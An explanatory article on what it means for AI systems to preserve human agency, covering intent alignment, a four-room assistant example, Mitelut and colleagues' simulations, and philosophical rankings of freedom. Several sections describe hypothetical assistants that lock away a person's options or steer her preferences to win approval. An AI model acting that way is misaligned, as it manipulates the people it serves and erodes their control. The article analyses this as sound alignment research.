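# Defining and preserving human agency as an objective for AI systems

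## What does it mean for an AI system to preserve a person's agency?

Agency is a person's capacity to choose goals and bring them about. Agency preservation is the requirement that an AI system's actions not reduce people's agency, now or later. It is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that act as people would want, and it draws on older work about freedom and power in philosophy, economics and information theory. Researchers took it up because people might lose influence over their own lives even if AI systems never disobey them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point to the risk that humans gradually lose control as AI systems take on more roles in society, through many transfers of control that each look unremarkable.

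In everyday use, "agency" has no precise meaning. *Agency Foundations* (catubc, 2023), a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes it as "a capacity to act and be an effective actor in the world". This covers achieving goals but not where the goals come from. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, 2023) gives priority to choosing goals. It defines agency as a forward-looking ability to select goals that serve one's well-being, with the means to reach them and without domination by others. Choosing goals and achieving them do not always go together. Someone whose assistant carries out every order may be very effective while pursuing goals that the assistant suggested, and a prisoner may choose goals freely but reach none of them. Neither definition provides a quantity that an AI system could compute, which it would need in order to weigh agency against anything else.

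### One world, two players

Much of the formal work uses a two-player Markov game, a model in which a person and an AI system act in the same world. The model has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment in all the detail the model contains. At each step, the person and the AI system each pick an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and both actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this probability as $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the human does $a_h$ and the robot does $a_r$. "Markov" means that the past affects what comes next only through the current state.

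In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a large game of this kind in an imitation of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house. Each state consists of an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks and the positions and inventories of both players. The possible actions are to move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and there are more than 20,000 of them in total.

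A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A person's policy also depends on her goal, since she walks one way if she wants coffee and another if she wants to sleep. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) represents a goal as the set of states in which it is achieved, so "be in the kitchen" is the set of all states in which she is in the kitchen. Because the human policy takes the goal as an input, a modeller can ask what would happen if the person wanted something different from what she wants now. Some goals, such as "never enter the room", concern a whole course of events, so no single state shows whether they are achieved. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that even these goals can be represented as sets of states if each state records the history that led to it.

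The last ingredient is a utility function, a rule giving each outcome a number, which the AI system acts to make as large as it can in expectation. "In expectation" means on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Models that run over many steps usually pay out the number in instalments, called rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues write the total as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R_t\right],$$

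where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less whenever it is below 1. In their game a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The two players of a Markov game may have different rewards. In the cooperative case, as *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines it, both receive the same. A cooperative assistant has no purposes of its own that could collide with the person's, so if she loses agency in such a game, rivalry is not the cause.

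### An assistant that tries to do what she wants

The usual name for such an assistant comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property, more narrowly, intent alignment. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so knowing more about its user can make an assistant better without making it more aligned. Christiano imagines an assistant that goes to the shop for apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. He counts that assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants.

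Christiano thinks the definition is very imprecise, and he finds "what H wants" harder to pin down than "trying". In a Markov game, what H wants is defined as the goal that the modeller wrote down, and trying is defined as maximising. Christiano warns against equating trying with maximising in trained systems, because their motives need not match the objective that training optimised. Natural selection, for example, optimised humans for reproduction, but people pursue many other things. Inside the model, the match holds by assumption. Equating what H wants with a written goal is a more important limitation here, because the utility function includes only the wishes that someone put into it.

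Research on helpful assistants mostly studies assistants that do not know the goal. The standard model is the assistance game, which Laidlaw and colleagues trace to Fern et al. (2014) and Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016). In this model, the human and the assistant share a reward, but only the human can observe the parameters that determine it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes this assumption.

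Learning a person's goal is hard. Laidlaw and colleagues studied the problem in a Minecraft building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. They found that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, easily built houses it knew in advance but gave little or no help when it had to infer the house from the player's behaviour. Their own method did much better. With its help, a simulated builder completed 79.8% of the house using 158 place-and-break actions, against 70.8% and 200 actions when building alone. These figures measure how much of the intended house was completed and how many actions the builder took, so they would be the same even if the assistant had made every other house impossible to build.

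To isolate that omission, we can assume a learning-free setting, in which the AI system already knows the world's dynamics and the person's goal. No real assistant is in this position, but the assumption rules out faulty learning as a cause of harm. An intent-aligned assistant in this setting has the right motive and the right information, so anything the person still loses cannot result from ill will or error.

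*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) is a partial precedent. It studies a Markov game in which the robot knows both its own objective and the human's, but the human does not know the robot's. Because the two objectives are separate, a person may do badly in the game simply because the robot is pursuing something else. In the cooperative version, differing objectives cannot explain a bad outcome either.

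Heitzig and Potham avoid errors about the goal differently. Their robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about what people actually want. It uses a given model of the world and of how people would behave under each of many possible goals. It therefore cannot be wrong about what a person currently wants, but it also cannot aim to satisfy that wish. The learning-free setting includes the person's actual wish, which is why satisfying the wish can conflict with preserving agency there.

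### Where the question comes from

Catalin Mitelut, Benjamin Smith and Peter Vamplew argue in *Position: Intent-Aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (a 2024 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning; preprint 2023) that truthful AI systems aligned only to human intent are insufficient, and that long-term human agency may need to be optimised separately and explicitly. Their argument, which they support with simulations, is based largely on the ways AI systems can change what people want.

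The question of definition is plainest in Mitelut's summary of the preprint, where he writes that researchers have not yet even conceptualised how to stop an otherwise benevolent, intent-aligned system from harming human agency. He calls this "a pre-learning problem not an RL problem" (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward). Nobody knows how even a perfectly trained, well-meaning AI system should represent human well-being and deal safely with people, which he considers a significant theoretical challenge. In his view better data would not solve it, and he compares it to a question he finds in Plato's *Republic*, how one might use unlimited power to design a just society.

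The idea of helping people by widening their options is older. Mitelut cites a 2021 proposal by Franzmeyer and others for an "altruistic" agent that enlarges the options of a "leader" agent whose goals may be unclear to it. Heitzig and Potham list earlier papers that task AI agents with increasing a user's influence over the environment, measured using information theory. Those proposals start with a quantity to increase. Mitelut asks the earlier question of what that quantity should capture once the assistant has nothing left to find out, and this question remains open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how three candidate quantities relate to one another, but they don't claim that any of them alone is a safe objective for an AI system.

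### The four-room example

A small example illustrates the difficulty. A person stands in a corridor with four rooms, and each of her possible goals is to be in a different room. She can walk towards any one of them, and she makes one attempt. She currently wants to be in room 1 and will walk towards it. The assistant knows this and knows exactly how the doors behave. A state records her location and the condition of the doors. The assistant has three options.

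- STATUS QUO: it does nothing. The doors stick, and she reaches the room she walks towards with probability 0.5. Otherwise she stays in the corridor.
- DELIVER: it carries her to room 1 whatever she does, and locks the other three rooms for good.
- OPEN: it repairs all four doors. She reaches whichever room she chooses with probability 0.9, and otherwise stays in the corridor.

| Assistant's choice | If she walks towards room 1 | If she walked towards room 3 instead | Chance that she gets her present wish |
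|---|---|---|---|
| STATUS QUO | room 1 (0.5) or corridor (0.5) | room 3 (0.5) or corridor (0.5) | 0.5 |
| DELIVER | room 1 (1) | room 1 (1) | 1 |
| OPEN | room 1 (0.9) or corridor (0.1) | room 3 (0.9) or corridor (0.1) | 0.9 |

If the utility function assigns 1 to every outcome in which she is in room 1 and 0 to every other outcome, expected utility is the probability that she ends up in room 1: 0.5 under STATUS QUO, 1 under DELIVER and 0.9 under OPEN. An assistant that maximises expected utility therefore picks DELIVER.

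The assistant would prefer DELIVER if the repaired doors worked with any probability $p$ below 1, not only 0.9. At $p = 1$, it would be indifferent between repairing four doors and locking three. Rooms 2, 3 and 4 do not affect the calculation because she does not want them now.

The assistant already knows everything, so knowing her better would not help her. A less certain assistant would be more likely to preserve her options. Suppose that it gave probability $q$ to her wanting room 1 and spread the rest over the other rooms. DELIVER would then satisfy her with probability $q$, while OPEN would satisfy her with probability 0.9 whichever room she wanted, because she walks to the room herself. The assistant would choose DELIVER only if $q$ were above 0.9, and if it thought all four rooms equally likely, DELIVER would score 0.25. In this example, the doors stay open only if the assistant is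 unsure enough of her goal. An assistance game can therefore protect a person's options as a by-product of the assistant's uncertainty about their goal, and the learning-free setting removes that protection.

The example relies heavily on the assumption that, at present, she cares only about where she ends up. If she also wanted the other rooms to stay within reach, DELIVER would fail by her own standards, and an assistant that knew all her wishes would take that into account.

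One view is that she lost nothing, because she is in the room she wanted and no other course would have put her there as surely. Another is that she lost access to the three locked rooms, which are worth nothing to her today but may be worth a great deal if she changes her mind tomorrow. A third is that she lost something whether or not she later changes her mind. Under DELIVER she would have landed in room 1 even if she had set off for room 3, so she did not bring about her arrival there.

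The size of the loss also depends on what we compare DELIVER with. She lost a 50% chance of entering any other room she might have chosen if we compare it with STATUS QUO, and a 90% chance if we compare it with OPEN, which the assistant could have provided but did not.

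## Why is it not enough that the AI knows exactly what a person wants?

In the four-room example, the assistant locks three rooms because its utility function contains only the person's present wish. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew think intent alignment leads to much larger losses. They argue in *Position* that intent-aligned AI systems converge on removing people's power to choose and control their present and future goals, and that this happens "by design rather than by accident".

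### How satisfying intent could erode agency

The argument starts from how little a present intention covers, as the locked rooms illustrate. It might seem that the assistant only needs to look further ahead. Suppose the person in the corridor will try again tomorrow, and that with probability $c$ she will want a different room by then. DELIVER is certain to satisfy her today and has probability $1 - c$ of satisfying her tomorrow, an average of $2 - c$ wishes over the two days. OPEN satisfies an average of 0.9 wishes a day, or 1.8 in total. An assistant that counted both days would therefore repair the doors if $c$ were above 0.2.

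This protection disappears if the assistant can influence $c$. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems will have this influence, because people's intentions come from their surroundings and AI systems are part of those surroundings. Mitelut's summary of the preprint includes a diagram of the usual approach to alignment, where nothing influences a person's evaluation of the AI system. His own diagram adds social and biological influences and the AI system itself.

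In *Agency engineering*, a 2022 forum post, Mitelut writes that progressives who hear that their group voted for a conservative policy will probably vote for it too, out of group loyalty and against their own core beliefs. In his view, people are at best good at deciding how to reach their goals, while language, culture and status do much to determine which goals they have.

Mitelut also asks what would happen if people gave an AI system a very large task, such as solving cancer. The system might change what people find acceptable, such as how closely they would let someone monitor their health. If they then approved of the result, it would be hard to tell whether they did so because the solution was good or because the system had changed their standards. He expects even well-aligned AI systems to influence people this way in the normal course of their work.

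But people can be influenced without losing agency. Society shaped people's goals long before AI existed, and teachers and friends often change what we want without making us less free. One reader of Mitelut's summary thought that modern cities, capitalism, religion, mass media and electoral democracy also deplete agency substantially, at least compared with some alternatives. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect AI systems to push people's goals in a harmful direction.

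Mitelut and colleagues argue that this reason comes from optimisation, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A person's approval is usually decent evidence that things are going well for her, but an optimiser can also raise approval by making her easier to please. In the two-day version of the example, an assistant that could keep her wanting room 1 would reduce $c$ to 0. DELIVER would then score 2, more than OPEN's 1.8.

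The summary describes a more gradual version of this process, in which an AI system balances many human values at once. The system keeps trading values that are hard to satisfy for ones that are easier, and people's options shrink over time.

How far this reasoning applies depends on what "intent-aligned" means. Under Christiano's definition, if the person wants to be in room 1 today, DELIVER scores 1 whatever $c$ is, and the assistant gains nothing by changing her future wishes. It might still change them as a side effect, since it has no reason to leave them alone. Mitelut and colleagues define an intent-aligned system as one that picks actions people would judge consistent with their intentions. Such a system can also succeed by changing how people judge. The claim that AI systems converge on removing agency is therefore much more convincing for systems that maximise approval or satisfied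 wishes over a long period than for those that carry out a present wish.

### Why people might not notice

Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people's disapproval of losing control would correct an AI system, because feeling in control is different from being in control. They argue that people evolved the feeling of agency as a proxy for real agency. This proxy worked well enough for most of human history because people's intentions and well-being were closely related. With AI systems far more capable than people, the feeling could remain after people had lost control.

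In *Agency engineering*, Mitelut describes a "boiling frog" condition in which people feel in charge, but other agents have engineered or selected many or all of their goals. People in this condition can still choose how to pursue those goals, but he considers that choice meaningless.

A variant of the four-room example shows how approval can miss a loss of agency. Suppose that under DELIVER the corridor floor moves so smoothly that the person believes she is walking. She sets off for room 1, arrives there and approves. She would find out that she had no say in where she went only if she tried to enter another room, and she has no reason to try. Her approval is sincere, but it is evidence only about the path she took, and agency also depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently. The example does not show how often approval would miss a loss of agency in practice.

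Mitelut also claims in his summary that predicting what someone will do by itself reduces that person's power over their world. As evidence that people may become easier to predict, he cites neuroscience research suggesting that brain activity might reveal a decision, in some cases before the person is aware of having made it.

A commenter on *Agency engineering* disagreed, arguing that a perfect predictor could exist only in a deterministic universe, so any threat to free will would come from determinism and not from the prediction. The commenter accepted that a powerful AI system could manipulate people in many ways. The four-room example supports a similar distinction between predicting a person and interfering with her. The assistant predicts the person perfectly whichever option it picks, yet under OPEN she can still reach any room with probability 0.9. She loses her options only when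 the assistant uses its prediction to justify locking the doors. Mitelut notes that Thomas Aquinas thought free will could survive an all-knowing God. On Mitelut's reading, this was mostly because this God was not interested in interfering.

Mitelut and colleagues distrust human judgement of how AI affects human agency, so they conclude in the preprint that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly evaluate this. In the summary, Mitelut recommends removing as much live human feedback as possible from safety evaluations. This follows if people cannot detect a loss of agency. However, it gives AI systems authority over a question that people would normally want to settle themselves, and without human feedback it would be harder to correct a system with the wrong idea of agency.

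### The simulations

Mitelut and colleagues support their argument with three small simulations. The simplest has four actions with different payoffs. The first yields 1 every time, and the last yields 100 but only once in a hundred tries. All four average 1 per try, so none is better in the long run.

The learner in the simulation does not know this. It estimates the value of each action by temporal-difference learning, which moves the old estimate part of the way towards each new payoff. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule is

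$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(r - V_{\text{old}}),$$

where $V$ is the estimated value and $r$ is the latest payoff. Over 10,000 steps, the learner ranked the actions very unevenly.

| Payoff | Chance of payoff | Average per try | Typical error of the estimate | Share of time ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 0.40 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.69 | 31% |
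| 100 | 1% | 1 | 2.28 | 18% |

The typical errors are long-run standard deviations calculated from the update rule, not simulation results. They assume that the learner updates all four estimates at every step. Each equals the standard deviation of the payoff multiplied by $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$ (about 0.23).

These errors explain the uneven ranking. When the rarest payoff arrives, it raises the estimate for that action from near 0 to about 10. The estimate then takes 22 tries without a payoff to fall below the true value of 1, so it is above 1 about a fifth of the time, close to the 18% in the simulation. The estimates never settle because the learning rate never falls. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate therefore prefers some actions over others because of this noise.

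If the learner knew the true values, it would have no reason to favour any of the four actions. The result concerns the effects of imperfect learning, so it gives little support to a claim about AI systems that know exactly what a person wants.

In the next simulation, the values of the actions drift at random to represent gradual changes in what people care about. The simulated person's choices remain spread across the four actions. The last simulation adds an AI system that works out which action is currently best, suggests it to the person and nudges its value. The nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but within 10,000 steps a single action comes to dominate.

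Mitelut and colleagues also tried two remedies in the simulation. The first was to fix the AI system's knowledge of a person's values at the start, which other researchers had proposed for recommender systems that polarise their users. This helped only partly, and Mitelut's summary describes the results as similar. The second, a hard limit on the nudge, preserved choice.

A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can eventually outweigh random drift. Suppose that at each step the drift moves an action's value up or down by one unit with equal probability, and the AI adds 1/200 of a unit to the value of the same action every time. The ups and downs mostly cancel, so after $n$ steps the typical net drift is $\sqrt{n}$ units, while the nudges add up to $n/200$. After 10,000 steps these are 100 and 50 units. After 40,000 steps both are 200, and beyond that the nudges are larger. A limit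 on the total nudge would work in this simplified model too, because the drift would keep growing after the nudges stopped.

The simulated AI nudges whichever action it considers best at the time, so an action that gets ahead by chance tends to stay ahead. Mitelut and colleagues warn about this feedback, and they built it into the simulation. An AI that nudged people towards neglected actions would presumably have kept their choices varied. The result shows that a weak but consistent influence can outweigh much stronger random changes, but it cannot show that real AI systems exert such an influence.

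This simulation also involves some learning. According to the summary, the AI has a perfect representation of human values, but it makes its suggestions by sampling the actions and learning from the results. The learning seems less important here than in the four-payoff simulation, because an AI that knew every value exactly and raised whichever was highest would create the same feedback.

It is also debatable whether the simulated person loses agency. All four actions remain available to her, unlike the rooms behind the locked doors, but how often she chooses each one changes. Someone who discovers a favourite meal and orders it every day also makes less varied choices, and we would not usually say that she had lost control of her life. The average total reward over 100 episodes was much larger with the AI than without it, so by that measure the AI improved the outcome. Calling the outcome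 a loss requires explaining what is wrong with how her preferences formed, and the simulation does not model how they formed.

### Would a fully aligned AI protect agency anyway?

Many people want to run their own lives, so an AI system that gave them everything they wanted would presumably let them. A commenter on Mitelut's summary called preferring agency "a paradigmatic human value" and saw problems of agency as a small part of the general problem of learning human values. If the commenter is right, the assistant that picks DELIVER has an incomplete utility function, and completing it would fix the problem.

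In the four-room example, this is easy to do. Suppose keeping the other three rooms within reach is worth $w$ to the person, on a scale where being in room 1 is worth 1. OPEN now scores $0.9 + w$ and DELIVER still scores 1, so the assistant repairs the doors whenever $w$ is above 0.1.

Mitelut replied that he broadly agreed, but that agency needs priority and should probably be kept outside standard optimisation. He thinks optimisation will otherwise put destructive pressure on truth and other human values. The example shows part of his worry. If the repaired doors worked only 60% of the time, $w$ would have to exceed 0.4 to save the other rooms, and a sufficiently attractive offer can outweigh any fixed $w$. But the person may want to make that trade. People often give up some control for convenience, and an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer based on guesses to a series of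 clarifying questions. If $w$ captures how much she cares about her options, giving agency more weight than $w$ would override her wishes.

His other reply is harder to answer. He argues that human values are flexible and that biology sets no hard limit on how far they can be depleted. A person's $w$ could shrink until she no longer minded the locked doors. Whether the assistant would then lock them depends on which version of her values it uses. If it judges every outcome by the values she holds today, locking the doors is still a loss of $w$, even if she will not mind later. If it goes by whatever she wants at the time, she loses that protection as her values change.

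The objection is also stronger for some kinds of wishes than for others. A person's present wishes are often narrow, and someone hurrying to room 1 may not be thinking about the other rooms. An AI system that served only those wishes could easily take away options she would have defended if asked. Her informed values, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to reflect, are much more likely to include her future freedom. They would also include how much of it she would be willing to trade for other things. An AI system that fully satisfied her informed values would protect her agency as much as it mattered to her, and it is hard to see why it should do more.

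Some commenters on *Agency engineering* had this stronger kind of alignment in mind. One distinguished "almost aligned" AI, which seems safe but gradually distorts society, from truly aligned AI, which actively protects people from the distorting influence of powerful technology. The commenter agreed that mistaking one for the other would be dangerous, but was less sure how likely that mistake was. Mitelut answered that intentions depend on social structures, and that nobody understands how intentions form well enough to specify what protecting them would involve. He thought the most optimistic reading was that AI would help people solve the problem of free will and then work with them to redesign human goals, which he called a very tall order.

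This reply also applies to informed values. Reflection requires information and usually conversation, and an AI system might supply both. A person's conclusions about how much her freedom matters could depend on which explanations she hears and in what order. An AI system meant to serve her informed values therefore needs some way to distinguish helping her reflect from steering her conclusions.

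The formal study *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes that distinction part of the definition of corrigibility, which requires an AI system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. It defines a variant called shutdown instructability and proves that a system meeting this requirement shuts down appropriately, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. This result supports the objectors, because it shows that a suitably strict requirement can protect autonomy without a separate objective for it. But corrigibility already rules out inappropriate influence, which Christiano's definition of intent alignment does not mention.

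AI systems might undermine human agency even if they never manipulated anyone. *against agents as an approach to aligned transformative ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that researchers have solved intent alignment and still finds superhuman AI agents liable to "hard break autonomy" by making humans obsolete. People might keep all their values and still have less influence over how things turn out, because AI agents would do everything better. A fully aligned AI could hold back if people wanted that enough to accept worse results.

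In the learning-free setting, the utility function must already include any protection for the person's agency. The objectors have a good case for including it as one of her values, without a separate objective. But whoever writes the function must still decide what $w$ stands for: how many rooms she can enter, how reliably she can enter them, whether she would want to, or whether the assistant could lock them again tomorrow.

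## Why is defining agency a conceptual problem and not only a technical one?

Suppose the assistant in the corridor can keep open either a library and a garden or three store cupboards. It knows how well every door works, what the person wants now and what she would do in any situation. Someone who thinks agency depends on the number of choices would have it keep the cupboards open, while someone who thinks agency depends on being able to do worthwhile things would have it keep the library and the garden open. The two agree on every fact, so more data or computing power would not settle their dispute.

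The dispute is an example of what Mitelut calls a "pre-learning problem". In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, he and his colleagues describe human agency as a largely unsolved problem in the humanities, biology, psychology, economics and neuroscience. Philosophers and economists have nevertheless developed several conceptions of agency, and each would require an AI system to preserve something different.

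### Four conceptions

The simplest conception is that people have more agency when they have more options, including options they never take. Standard consumer theory ignores the options not taken, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987). It values the set of things a person can afford only by the one she picks, so she would count as equally well off if all the others became unavailable. An assistant that maximises expected utility evaluates DELIVER in the same way. Sen argued for looking beyond outcomes by contrasting a starving man with a fasting man, as Silva-Leander (2011) recalls. Neither eats, but the fasting man could. However, a person can have many options and little control over her life, for instance if she can buy fifty brands of toothpaste but cannot choose her job.

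Sen's own conception adds a standard of value. A person's capability is the range of lives she could actually lead, and it matters because it lets her be and do what she has reason to value, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. Sen also wrote of an "agency aspect" of persons, which, according to *Marx and Sen on Freedom*, emphasises people's ability to form objectives and have them realised. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who also developed the capability approach, lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, but Sen has declined to fix such a list.

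The main argument for the capability conception is that freedom from interference can be worth very little. Sen describes a poor and hungry man whom nobody has stopped from looking for work or a higher wage. His freedom in this "negative" sense is intact, but he still cannot feed himself. Sen adds that many major modern famines happened when food was fairly plentiful. Groups such as landless labourers starved because they could no longer get food through what they owned or could exchange, although nobody had violated their negative freedoms.

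The political philosopher Philip Pettit is more concerned with who controls a person's options. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends freedom as non-domination, which means that no one else has unchecked power to interfere with a person, even if that power is never used. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may have many options and achieve a great deal, but only while the master stays kind, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. A person can also be free from domination but lack capability, as when a farmer who has no master may starve because drought ruined his crops.

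A fourth conception concerns the desires behind a person's choices. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt noted that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving not to move him. If he gives in, he acts on a desire he rejects, and having many other options does not help him much. Frankfurt held that a contented addict, who is glad to have the craving, takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will is not free because the craving would win even if he turned against it.

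The philosopher John Christman thinks the history of a desire matters too. In his account from the early 1990s, a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist its development (or would not have, had she paid attention to it) and nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. If someone secretly dosed the contented addict until he came to like the drug, the addict might pass Frankfurt's test but fail Christman's.

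Three changes to the four-room example show how the conceptions differ. At the start, all four rooms are open and nobody can lock them.

| Change | Having options | Achieving what she has reason to value | Non-domination | Acting on her own desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms 2 to 4 collapse and ten copies of room 1 open | gain, from 4 rooms to 11 | loss | no change | no change |
| The assistant adds two useful rooms and acquires a key that can lock every door | gain | gain | loss | no change |
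| She becomes addicted to something in room 1 and is glad of it | no change | no change, if she could still reach another room by trying | no change | depends on whether we apply Frankfurt's test or Christman's |

### Why three simple axioms lead to counting

Of these conceptions, having options seems the easiest to measure. Pattanaik and Xu made the classic attempt in economics in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They proposed three plausible axioms for comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer, and proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank the sets by counting their options, a rule they called the "naive principle".

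The theorem starts with a finite collection of options. An opportunity set is any non-empty set of these options, from which the person can take exactly one. We write $A \succsim B$ if set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$, $A \succ B$ if it offers more, and $A \sim B$ if the two offer the same amount. The ranking must be reflexive, so that every set offers at least as much freedom as itself. It must also be transitive, so that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. The survey *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) gives the axioms in this form:

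- Indifference between no-choice situations: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for all options $x$ and $y$. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is.
- Monotonicity: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ are different. Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- Independence: $A \succsim B$ if and only if $A \cup \{z\} \succsim B \cup \{z\}$, for any option $z$ that is in neither $A$ nor $B$. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

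The theorem states that a reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \geq |B|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$.

Counting satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, we start with two sets of one option each, $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$, which offer equal freedom. By independence, they stay equal if we add the same options to both, one at a time. Replacing $x$ with $y$ therefore never changes how much freedom a set offers. Such replacements can turn any set into any other of the same size, so by transitivity all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

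For example, adding room 2 to both sides of $\{1\} \sim \{3\}$ gives $\{1,2\} \sim \{2,3\}$, and adding room 3 to both sides of $\{2\} \sim \{4\}$ gives $\{2,3\} \sim \{3,4\}$. So $\{1,2\} \sim \{3,4\}$, although these two sets have no room in common.

To compare sets of different sizes, we need monotonicity. We start with $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$ and again add the same options to both sides. This shows that removing an option from a set always reduces freedom, as long as at least one option is left. If $A$ is larger than $B$, we can remove options from $A$ until the two are the same size. The reduced set offers exactly as much freedom as $B$, so $A$ must offer more.

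None of the axioms involves numbers, and Pattanaik and Xu did not assume that every pair of sets can be compared. Under the no-choice axiom, differences between single options do not affect the ranking. Independence extends this to sets of every size, so sets are ranked only by how many options they contain.

In the four-room example, DELIVER locks three rooms, which reduces the count from 4 to 1, so the rule captures that loss. But STATUS QUO and OPEN get the same count, because the rule treats each option as if choosing it guaranteed getting it, even though the corridor doors sometimes stick. Empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions can carry into future states, accounts for the chance that a door sticks.

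### Similar options and worthless options

The independence axiom is doubtful when options resemble each other. Suppose one person can enter only room 1 and another only room 2, so neither has a choice. If both then gain access to an exact copy of room 2, the axiom implies that they are still equally free, but only the first person can choose between two rooms that differ.

Ryan describes two attempts to deal with this. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) proposed sorting options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to each other, and then counting the groups. Ten copies of room 1 then count only once. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) instead represented options as points in space and included their range in the ranking. An option that lies between existing ones does not extend that range.

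Both proposals need information that the options do not provide. Two rooms that differ only in their light may be the same to someone who wants to sleep and very different to a painter. Someone must make a value judgement about which differences matter.

In papers from the early 1990s, Sen raised a more basic objection, that we cannot judge freedom without considering what people prefer. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office in two situations, one where he may only hop on one leg and one where he may only walk normally. He thought it absurd to say that he has equal effective freedom in both, as the no-choice axiom requires. A similar argument applies to monotonicity, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

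A defender of counting could reply that hopping home is a worse option but does not give a person less freedom. Sen himself distinguished the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a claim about extent, but it makes counting less suitable as an objective for an AI system, which could raise the count by adding options that nobody would want.

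Using a person's present preferences creates the opposite problem. *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse* (Gekker and Piggins, 2009) illustrates it with two menus. One offers only steak, and the other offers monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. If only the best dish on each menu mattered, someone who likes steak best would prefer the first menu, although it leaves her no choice. By the same rule, the person in the corridor loses nothing when the assistant locks rooms 2, 3 and 4, because her favourite is still available.

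### Whose preferences should count?

Present preferences are even less reliable when people adapt them to what they can get. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. To compare his freedom before and after the ban, Costella applies a rule that pools the options from both situations and counts how many of the best ones each situation contains. By Bob's old preferences, the count falls from one to zero. By his new preferences, the best option is farming, which was available all along, so he is as free as he was before. Costella thinks this result conflicts with common sense.

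Robert Sugden and others proposed using the preferences that a person in Bob's position might reasonably have. Wanting to be a doctor is reasonable, so the ban still reduces Bob's freedom after he stops minding it. In a 1998 version by Pattanaik and Xu, an option counts only if it is the best in its set according to at least one reasonable preference. If room 4 were on fire and reasonable people disagreed only about which of the other three was best, the corridor's count would be 3.

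This does not fully answer Sen, because hopping is trivially the best option in a set that contains nothing else. Jones and Sugden had found the underlying conflict in 1982. They considered two principles alongside the no-choice axiom. Adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already in the set, and otherwise it leaves freedom unchanged. If every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, these requirements imply

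$$\{\text{walk}, \text{hop}\} \succ \{\text{hop}\} \sim \{\text{walk}\} \sim \{\text{walk}, \text{hop}\},$$

so a set would offer more freedom than itself. At least one of the three requirements has to go.

Sen's example is a reason to give up the no-choice axiom, and a second rule in Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 paper does so. When comparing two sets, the rule first removes any option that every reasonable person would reject in favor of something in the other set, so being able only to walk ranks above being able only to hop.

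Sugden doubted that adding a desirable option always increases freedom, at least if choice matters because it exercises people's judgement. Someone choosing among three comparable jobs has to think hard about what she wants. If she is then offered a fourth job that is obviously better, she no longer has to. Whether she has gained or lost agency depends on why choice is valuable.

The result also depends on how many preferences we accept as reasonable. If we accept every possible preference, each option is the favourite under at least one of them, and the 1998 counting rule just counts the options. If we accept only one preference and it has no ties, every set scores 1, however many options it contains. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, and we cannot use mathematics to decide which preferences to accept.

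Costella reviews several ways to decide which preferences are reasonable. A preference could count as reasonable if an objective theory supports it, if the person might hold it in future, or if enough people in her society hold it. None of these definitions is generally accepted. Constanze Binder's 2019 proposal derives reasonable preferences from a person's own identities and deeper values. But people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and outsiders would find it hard to learn this from them.

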